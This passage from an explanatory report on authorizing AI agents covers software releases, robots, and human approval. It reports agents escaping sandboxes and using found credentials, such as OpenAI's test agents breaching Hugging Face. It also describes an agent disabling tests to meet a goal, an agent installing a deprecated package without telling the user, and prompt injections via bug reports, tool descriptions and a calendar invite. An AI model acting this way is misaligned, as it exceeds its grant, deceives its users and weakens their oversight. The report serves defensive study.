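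The theorem rules out only a test that always gives an answer and is always right. People can still prove a particular program safe, and a checker can refuse everything it can't prove safe, though it will also refuse some good releases. AI reviewers also find many flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But it missed about 190, and someone who wants to hide a flaw can keep rewriting it until a reviewing model misses it too.

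Limiting what version 12 can access while it runs is more reliable. If the program had been required to prepare each statement with a database credential that could read only one supplier's records, the faulty query would have found no other supplier's prices to send.

### A fix that failed months later

Some of a program's effects depend on conditions that don't exist during testing, so they may appear long after release. Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 came from a fix it had released for some of its network servers in July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes a careful release that spread worldwide over several weeks, followed by more than three months without trouble. Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* reports that the outage did not involve AI agents.

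The fix contained a defect that made servers stop responding under some kinds of heavy traffic. In November, Microsoft Teams switched to the same servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of use for an unrelated reason. More than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they mostly used machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe.

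An authorization layer would have had no basis for blocking the July release, because the people who made it were authorized to do so and all the evidence available at the time was good.

### An agent that can edit its own limits

Some changes are dangerous because they alter what the agent is allowed to do next. This can happen if the company keeps its policy file and release settings alongside the code that the agent maintains.

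| What the agent changes | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The policy file | The limit on a payment rises from €5,000 to €50,000. |
| Permissions | The agent's account can approve its own releases. |
| Build settings | New versions go live without passing the tests. |
| Secrets, such as stored keys | A program that could only read bank balances receives a key that can make payments. |

An agent might do any of these without bad intent. If its goal is to release version 12 and a test keeps failing, turning off the test is the quickest way to meet that goal.

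To find out how much authority an agent has, a company can list what the agent is allowed to do, add any permissions it could gain by doing those things, and repeat until the list stops growing. For example, suppose an agent is allowed to edit the build settings, and the build job can read the company's secrets, including its payment key. The agent could then change the settings so that the build job gives it the key, and use the key to spend the company's money.

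Changes that create new authority are easier to control than ordinary code changes because a check can detect them by the file or setting they touch. A policy can forbid the agent to edit those files and settings, provided the policy is stored where the agent can't change it.

### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an outsider got instructions into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, telling the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the failure to an access token in the build settings whose permissions were too broad. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

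SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the intruder's first submission to 13 July and the release to 17 July, based on what a person claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, but far fewer users may have received version 1.84.0.

AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. That was luck, because the token was valid and the release process, working as designed, released code that nobody at Amazon had meant to include. An authorization layer on the user's computer might have refused the deletions, but only if it was separate from the extension, because anyone who can change the extension can also remove a check inside it.

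### Cline and the agent that sorted bug reports

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes how a February 2026 compromise at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, began with an AI agent that had no permission to release anything. Cline had set up the agent in December 2025 to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so a report with planted instructions could get it to run a stranger's code. The agent had permission only to read Cline's code and write on the reports, but it shared some storage with the job that publishes releases, and that job had access to the publishing keys.

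- **1 January:** the security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported the weakness, and Cline did not act on the report.
- **9 February:** Khan made it public. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages.
- **17 February:** someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed a different agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

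LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that posed no security risk. That seems too generous, because an agent that can run commands gives attackers another way into a computer, and the owners of these computers never asked for the agent.

Nobody had altered Cline's source code, so reviewing it would have revealed nothing. The agent's narrow permissions didn't protect the company either, because they didn't limit how other jobs used the storage the agent shared with them.

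### Poisoned tools, packages and skills

Coding agents also bring in software from outside. Many connect to MCP servers, programs that provide tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Agents can also load skills, which are written instructions for doing a job. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains a difference between the two that matters for authorization. Software can record and check the arguments in a call to an MCP server, but a skill works inside the model's reasoning, so people can only guess which instruction led to a later action.

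The security company Ox Security published figures on both in November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that between July and October, Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, its Python counterpart PyPI, MCP servers and skills. The percentages below are shares of the components Ox flagged as suspicious. Tool poisoning means putting hostile instructions in the material that describes a tool to an agent.

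| Found in flagged components | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component | 16% | 0% |

These figures don't measure how common malicious components are, and they depend on Ox's judgement of what is suspicious. But they suggest that scanning for hostile code would miss many bad skills, because the attack is in their text. For example, 44% of the flagged skills included instructions for the agent to send data out.

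Comparing versions also has limited value. Of the flagged MCP servers, 82% were malicious from the first version Ox observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with. Of the same flagged servers, 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where customers can't inspect the code.

A component can also change while its version number stays the same. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that one MCP server had run with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks. Its settings fixed the version of the server but not of the packages it relied on, and 23 of its 69 packages changed (Help Net Security, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, 2026). These changes mattered because the MCP servers on the workstation had access to systems such as the company's firewall.

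Corelight then froze the software on five servers by installing it once from a list that identified every package by its digital fingerprint. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and the installed packages matched the list every time. But frozen software doesn't receive security fixes. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have downloaded that day.

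Agents also choose bad components when no attacker is involved. Glow Labs studied coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of them, the agent seems to have taken the server's name from its training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). The study included only sessions with an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often coding agents choose one. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

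A policy can prevent this by allowing only approved components with known fingerprints, but it can't ensure that an approved component is safe. One of the abandoned servers, which lets agents control a web browser, has a flaw that lets an attacker run any command on the computer by planting text. Once the user has allowed the agent to browse, the attack needs no further permission.

### Two people for one release

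Separation of duties can stop an agent from releasing its own mistakes. The agent writes the code, somebody else approves it, and a separate system deploys it. If the manager asked for version 12, a programmer at the company would have to read the changes before the system deployed it.

A company can require approval for an AI agent's changes and still lose that protection. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, but the agent was reportedly working with an engineer's broader permissions.

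Amazon blames the outage on misconfigured access controls, not AI, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon's explanation is largely compatible with blaming the agent, since the excess permission made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that the missing control was separation of duties.

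The role of AI in Amazon's later outages is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

The reviewer who gives a second approval can still miss mistakes. The approval probably adds less protection if the reviewer is another copy of the same AI model, because both copies may miss the same ones.

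### What signatures, stages and rollback leave

A signed build comes with provenance, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced it. Cline now publishes its npm package this way and no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. Software that required this record would have rejected version 2.3.0, which someone published with a stolen token.

The signature doesn't show that the build system did what its owners wanted. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a widely used collection of web software, in about six minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports that the packages carried valid provenance because the attacker had abused TanStack's real release process. TanStack said that nobody had stolen an npm token. In September, the security firm CloudSEK linked another campaign to a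 compromised package with valid provenance, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026). Cline was therefore right to sign its releases and also to stop its publishing jobs from using shared storage.

In a staged release, a small share of users receives the new version first. How much this helps depends on how often a fault appears. If a fault affects one request in 100,000 and the first stage handles 10,000 requests, the chance of seeing it even once is:

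1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

With a million requests, the chance is above 99.99%. But if version 12 has a mistake that appears only on the first of the month, no number of mid-month requests would reveal it.

Rolling back to the previous version stops a faulty program from doing more harm, but it doesn't make stolen keys secret again. Microsoft couldn't use its normal rollback in November because the faulty code was months old, so its engineers had to write a fix.

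The table applies the four controls to the cases above.

| Case | Separation of duties | Signed build | Staged release | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | Helps if the reviewer notices the faulty query | No help | No help if every stage ends before the first of the month | Stops the next mailing |
| Amazon Q | Would have stopped the code if every change needed a second person's approval | No help, because the official process built it | Fewer users would have received it | Left the code on machines that already had it |
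| Cline | No help, because the attacker bypassed the review | Would have stopped it if users' software required provenance | Fewer users would have received it | Left OpenClaw installed |
| Microsoft's July fix | Little help | No help | Did not reveal the defect | Not available by the normal method |

### Agents that go beyond their grant

All four controls depend on the agent using the release process. An agent can also exceed its grant by using access that nobody intended it to have. The PocketOS agent did this with a token it found in an unrelated file.

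The most serious public case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an environment meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Oxford professor Philip Torr described this as a problem of misspecified goals.

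Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an unknown AI agent, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, public datasets or the software it supplies. At that point it was still checking whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

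The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 24 July with advice for organisations that use agents. It recommended giving agents only the permissions their tasks need, isolating them, monitoring and logging what they do, and requiring a person to approve actions with serious effects. It also advised checking outside tools before use and increasing agents' autonomy gradually. The agency pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately left off some of its usual safeguards for the test, so the incident did not reflect normal use.

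This advice is sensible, but most of it is for the organisation that runs the agent. Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's permissions or monitoring, so it had to rely on its own defences. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber recommends that companies put limits in the systems an agent connects to, not just in its instructions.

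In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used access outside their limits in more than 1,800 scenarios, run in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios. The figure does not estimate the rate in everyday work, where agents can usually finish a task without breaking out of anything. The newest models also said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect caution during tests.

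Public reports of such incidents seldom contain enough detail to show which control failed. The security company Manifold Security collected 59 cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and the median delay before disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

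A policy restricts only the actions that are checked against it, so a stricter deployment rule would not stop an agent that can bypass the check with a publishing key it has found. The company has to keep such keys where the agent can't read them and block network routes the agent doesn't need.

### Code deployment under the four conditions

The verdict is different for a release and for a change to the rules.

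| Action | Reaches the check | Looks different there | Policy can forbid it | Refusal does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a program with a hidden fault | Yes, if the agent has no other way to deploy | No | Not without blocking good releases too | Usually |
| Editing permissions, build settings or secrets | Yes, if the agent can't reach them by another route | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Installing an unapproved tool or package | Only if the check covers every way to install software | Yes, if the check compares fingerprints | Yes | Usually |
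| Using a key found outside the agent's limits | Often not | Yes, if the service can tell the agent from the key's owner | Yes | Usually |

Most releases can wait a day, but an urgent security fix can't, so refusing one may leave a known hole open.

An authorization layer can therefore stop a coding agent from rewriting its own limits or approving its own work, as long as the agent can't bypass the check. The layer can't show that an approved program will behave well. The invoice company should let the agent propose version 12, have a programmer approve it, and have a separate system deploy it using keys the agent can't read. The company should also run version 12 with its own narrow credentials, because the reviewer may miss the faulty query too.

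## Physical machines: harm that depends on state and timing

AI agents can now control robots, vehicles, the heating and ventilation of buildings, and industrial plant. Mistakes with these machines can injure people, and an injury can't be undone by the kind of rollback that limits the damage from a faulty software release. Suppose Harrow Print uses an agent to run its print shop. The agent moves stacks of paper with a robot arm and controls the fan that clears solvent vapour from the room. An authorization layer lets it move the arm between positions A and B and turn the fan on and off.

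- At 10:00 the agent sends the command "move arm to position B". Nobody is nearby, and the arm delivers the paper.
- At 10:05 it sends the same command while a technician is leaning over position B to clear a paper jam. The arm could kill the technician.

An agent may have permission to send a movement command that is safe at one time and dangerous at another, because safety depends on the state of the machine and its surroundings, such as positions, speeds, temperatures and where people are standing.

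The company could connect the check to a sensor that detects people at position B, but the reading can go out of date before the movement ends. If the movement takes four seconds, the technician can step into position B one second after the check has allowed the movement.

Refusing a command can be just as dangerous. Suppose the agent tries to turn on the fan, but the check can't reach its policy service and refuses by default. The vapour then builds up until a spark could ignite it. Similarly, a vehicle could be stranded on a railway crossing if a check refuses its next command to drive forward. Refusal is a sensible default for payments, but no default is always safe for a machine that must keep acting.

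### Four ways a control action becomes unsafe

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for analysing such hazards. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas, calls each command from a controller to a machine a control action. Analysts look for the conditions in which each control action would lead to a hazard. An aircraft's automatic brakes, for example, must come on during landing but stay off during a normal takeoff. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that shifts a moving vehicle into park.

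The handbook lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The examples in this table come from the print shop.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would refusing a command help? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The agent leaves the fan off while vapour builds up. | No, because there is no command to refuse. |
| It gives the command when that is hazardous | The agent moves the arm to B while the technician is there. | Yes, if the check knows about the technician. |
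| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent starts the arm before the guard door has closed, or starts the fan too late. | Yes for the arm, no for the fan. |
| It stops the action too soon or continues it too long | The agent leaves a drying heater on until the paper scorches. | Usually not, because the check has already allowed the heater to start. |

Refusing commands therefore helps mainly with the second kind of failure and part of the third. Even with the second kind, refusal can make things worse. The handbook's examples of this kind include braking too weakly during a landing, and a check that refused the weak braking command would leave the aircraft with no braking.

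Designers can set up the controls so that a check can prevent some of the other failures. If stopping the fan requires its own command, the check can block that command while vapour remains. If permission to run the heater expires after a minute, the agent has to ask again, and the check can block the request. But a fan that stopped whenever its permission expired would create a new hazard.

The handbook calls the four categories "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action fits one of them, though analysts can still overlook particular cases. Analysts turn each unsafe action they find into a constraint on the controller. Some constraints are prohibitions, such as "do not brake during a normal takeoff", which suit an authorization policy. Others are obligations, such as "brake within a set number of seconds after touchdown". As Schneider's seller example showed, a monitor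 that can only block actions can't enforce an obligation, so something else has to apply the brakes.

Analysts also use STPA to find the causes of unsafe commands. One common cause is that the controller is wrong about the machine's state, perhaps because it assumes that an earlier command worked.

### Therac-25: valid commands and a mismatched machine

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is the classic example of such a mismatch. It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The best documented happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, a patient came in for an electron treatment of 180 rads (the rad is a unit of radiation dose).

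1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then quickly went back and changed it to "e" for electrons.
2. One part of the software set the machine's turntable for electrons. Another part was still adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it missed the correction. The beam settings stayed on X-rays.
3. The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready. The operator turned on the beam.
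4. The machine delivered perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. It then paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far *below* the one requested.
5. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed the key to continue. The patient, who was trying to get up, felt another shock.

The patient died five months later. The same fault killed another patient at the clinic after an overdose in April.

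An ordinary authorization check would have allowed the treatment, because the operator was entitled to give it and had entered valid values. In STPA's terms, the operator gave the "beam on" command when it was hazardous, so refusing it would have prevented the overdose. To detect the hazard, a check would have had to compare the turntable's position with the beam settings, which the software apparently never did.

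An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error but also had independent protective circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew fuses and tripped breakers, most often when new students entered settings in unusual ways. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software in the Therac-25 and left out some of the hardware protection.

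The Tyler accidents followed an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. After that overdose, a consultant recommended in September 1985 that a separate device verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. AECL's safety analysis had excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told clinics to remove the key that let operators go back and edit a setting. In January 1987, a different software error at a clinic in Yakima, Washington, gave a patient perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual bugs is not the way to make such a machine safe. AECL's eventual repairs included a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

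In *The Therac-25*, Leveson found that thirty years after the accidents, software still often replaced standard hardware backups and often controlled the ones that remained.

### Robots driven by AI models

Early research on robots controlled by language models mostly explored abilities such as planning and navigation. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompts could make such systems cause harm. Robey and colleagues tried seven harmful tasks, five times each, on each of three systems: a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog. Direct requests worked in 5, 1 and 3 of the 35 trials, respectively. RoboPAIR, an automated method that rewrites requests until they succeed, worked in all 35 trials on each system.

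These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the self-driving model only wrote plans without moving a car. Two other findings still matter. Robey and colleagues point out that a command to walk forward is harmful only if someone is in the way, so a model can't judge it by its words alone. They also found that the robot dog's language model could turn off the dog's obstacle avoidance, so that safety function was not independent of the agent.

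Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that these models' mistakes can have irreversible physical effects. Researchers have tested the models in several ways that don't depend on a persuasive attacker.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated scenes in which the same motion is safe in one and dangerous in the other. In one pair, a robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The benchmark has 51 risky scenarios, and the main test used ten pairs. As four models trained only on safe examples got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The model π₀ at first completed neither version of a pouring task. By the end of training, it completed the safe version in 24% of runs and the unsafe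 one, which involved electronics, in 18%.

A weak robot can seem safe because it drops whatever it picks up. Chen and colleagues also tried having a second AI model watch the scene and make the robot hold still if it detected danger, but this model missed some dangers too. Training the robot to refuse worked poorly when the safe and unsafe scenes looked or sounded alike.

*RedVLA* (2026) changed the scene around physical robot arms but kept their instructions the same. In the original scenes, the arms performed three harmless tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl, with over 90% success. When a knife was placed on the target object or cups in the arm's path, the robots grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. There were only ten trials per task, but the result shows that the risk of carrying out an instruction can't be judged from the instruction alone.

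A robot can also complete a harmless task in a dangerous way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the behavior of 24 models during simulated tasks against limits on contact force, tilt and other quantities.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Tabletop, 15 models that succeeded more than 90% of the time | 18–28% of all runs broke a safety limit |
| Kitchen, 9 models | 38–56% of successful runs broke a safety limit |

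The simulations contained no people, and some limits were strict. Pushing another object more than 5 mm counted as a violation, so "unsafe" often meant something much milder than an injury. The force limit was 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg object. Fan and colleagues based it on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for contact between people and robots, but don't present it as a certified safety threshold.

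Some limits also depended on the task. A robot carrying a cup had to keep it within 15 degrees of upright, but this rule did not apply to putting a bottle into a wine rack, which requires tilting. Extra training based on the safety measurements raised one model's share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%, which still left about one run in eleven over a limit.

### A calendar invitation that operated a home

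An agent can cause physical effects without a robot body. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a user's home. The invitation contained planted instructions, which the assistant read when the user later asked about upcoming events. It could then open the windows or turn on the boiler.

The researchers ran all 14 attack scenarios, including this one, on their own accounts. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. On their scale, turning on a boiler had a moderate effect on safety, while opening a window had a severe one because a burglar could climb in. These ratings depend on the home, since most burglars couldn't reach an open window on the tenth floor, but a small child could fall from it.

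The researchers told Google on 22 February 2025. Google then added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that, with such protections, the remaining risks ranged from very low to medium.

The command to open the window was probably the same one the assistant would send for its owner, so, as with email, a check can detect the attack only by tracing where the request came from. But tracing the request to the owner would not show whether a child was standing at the window.

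### Defences that act on the machine's state

Engineers have long protected people from machines without knowing why a controller sends a command. At Harrow Print, such protections could work as follows.

| Defence | Use in the print shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | The motor can't move the arm faster than a set speed or push harder than a set force. | A slow arm can still trap someone or carry a knife. |
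| Interlock | The arm has no power while the guard door is open. | It covers only the condition that its sensor measures. |
| Safety-rated controller | A separate computer, built to detect its own faults, monitors the sensors and can stop the arm. | It can still enforce a badly chosen rule. |
| Emergency stop | A button cuts power to the arm. | Someone has to notice the danger and press it in time. |
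| Fallback to a safe state | If the agent stops responding, simpler controls take over. | The safe state differs between machines and situations. |

Speed limits work even if no sensor detects the technician. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing the arm from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts its energy to a sixteenth. It also gives people more time to move away.

Stopping a moving arm depends on how quickly the system reacts. If the arm and the technician are moving towards each other, the distance between them shrinks before braking begins by:

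(arm speed + walking speed) × reaction time

Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second and the technician walks towards it at 1.6. With a reaction time of 53 milliseconds, the median for the online version of Uchibeke's authorization function, the two come about 14 cm closer. With a two-second delay, perhaps while a large AI model examines a camera image, they come 5.2 metres closer. The arm then needs more distance to brake. Even a fast check doesn't help if it runs only once, before the movement begins. A safety controller keeps checking until the arm stops.

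An interlock is a form of authorization that depends on the machine's state instead of the agent's rights. Because it can cut the motor's power, it works whether a command comes from the agent, a technician or an intruder. The agent must not be able to change the interlock's settings or supply its sensor readings, because the interlock would then no longer be independent of the agent.

Emergency stops are a poor defence against fast harm. The first overdose in Tyler took less than a second, too little time for anyone to press a button. Stopping can also be the wrong response. The arm should usually stop, but one pressing on someone may need to move back. The fan should keep running, a vehicle should clear a railway crossing before it stops, and an aircraft in flight has to keep flying.

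Harrow Print could therefore connect the fan to a vapour sensor that turns it on without going through the agent. This simple control meets the obligation that an authorization layer can't enforce. The agent could still run the fan harder to make the room more comfortable, but it could not turn the fan off while the sensor detected vapour.

### Official guidance for operational technology

Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including industrial controls, building management, fire systems and electronic door locks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main official guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. The guidance is voluntary and aimed at critical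 infrastructure such as dams and water treatment.

The four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether a particular use makes sense, to establish governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Their practical advice includes the following:

- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because of safety concerns and delays.
- Set safe operating bounds for each device.
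- Make sure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Send data out to the AI system where possible, instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control network.
- Test AI systems away from live equipment first.

CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control or the safety standards for critical infrastructure. According to the guidance, large language models typically work in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines. An agent that directly controls the arm and fan at Harrow Print would go well beyond that typical use.

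Some of the advice is hard to combine. A person may be too slow to intervene, and CISA acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Manual control is a good fallback only if staff can still operate the equipment, but the guidance lists losing those skills as a risk of relying on AI. Companies that depend on manual control should therefore practise it.

In their newer guidance on agents, published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. They warn that fixed permission checks often miss the context of a decision, and the safety of a command such as "move arm to position B" depends on that context. They also recommend analysing the security of agents with system-theoretic methods, a family that includes STPA.

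### Physical machines under the four conditions

The table assumes that the authorization layer examines each command once, before it runs.

| Failure | Reaches the check | Looks different there | Policy can forbid it | Refusal does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a speed or temperature above a fixed limit | Yes, if the agent has no other way to control the machine | Yes | Yes | Usually |
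| Turning off a safety function | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Moving the arm to an occupied position | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the check has a current and reliable sensor reading | Yes | Usually, if the arm can safely stay where it is |
| Continuing a movement after someone steps into its path | No, the check has already allowed it | No | Not with a check that runs only once | Not applicable |
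| Failing to start the fan | No, there is no command | No | No, a ban can't make the agent act | Not applicable |

The first two rows are ordinary authorization problems. The other three need controls that measure the machine's state, keep measuring it while the machine runs, and can act on their own.

Harrow Print should let the agent choose which stack to move and when, under a policy that fixes the permitted positions and denies the agent access to the safety settings. A separate controller should stop the arm whenever someone comes too close, and the vapour sensor should be able to start the fan. If the company can't afford those controls, it should put the arm behind a locked guard and deny the agent access to the fan, because a stricter list of permitted commands would not protect the technician at position B.

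## Approval by a person before the action

An authorization layer can pass a tool call to a person when its policy gives no clear answer. This is the "escalate" outcome in Uchibeke's function. The call then runs only if the person approves it, so their approval is part of the authorization.

Approval by a person can help when a harmful action looks the same as a permitted one, because the person may know something that isn't covered by the check. For example, the manager may remember that the leaflets on Harrow Print's invoice never came. But approval adds a delay. If a payment is due at midnight and the manager is asleep, the payment will be missed, just as if the manager had refused it.

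### What makes an approval count

A manager's approval protects the company only if the manager knows what the action is, understands its effect and is free to refuse it.

**Knowing the action.** *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to email a report to their boss. The agent, controlled by an attacker, also blind-copies the attacker and omits this from its description of the email. Fifteen AI models acting as approvers all approved the email based on that description. All 15 refused when ordinary software wrote the description from the actual tool call. Even an honest summary can be a poor basis for approval because it can hide the decisive step among many others (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026).

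**Understanding the effect.** *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The request is accurate and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by finding out how the agent made the file.

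**Freedom to refuse.** A manager can realistically refuse a payment only if they have enough time to read the whole batch and can reject one payment while releasing the rest. Suppose the assistant presents 200 payments 20 minutes before the bank's cut-off on the last day of the month, with one button to approve them all. The manager can refuse, but then every supplier gets paid late.

### How people approve requests in practice

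Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval, so they do say no when they read closely.

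In a controlled study, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue.

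The testers had none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the approval prompts. Real users may well be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs and gave each person 12 requests, half of them harmful.

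| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

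Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from the combined statement could be due to chance. The statement didn't help with harms that depended on a chain of steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with either of the last two designs.

These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably in part because every second request was harmful. People who aren't expecting an attack do much worse. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people were given realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed that it was deceiving them.

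People also approve actions they understand but never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed those seven 40% of the time. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want $12 travel insurance, but 12 of 34 people also let the agent read private messages.

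Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act. This group blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that was asked to approve each action.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

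### How much a busy reviewer can stop

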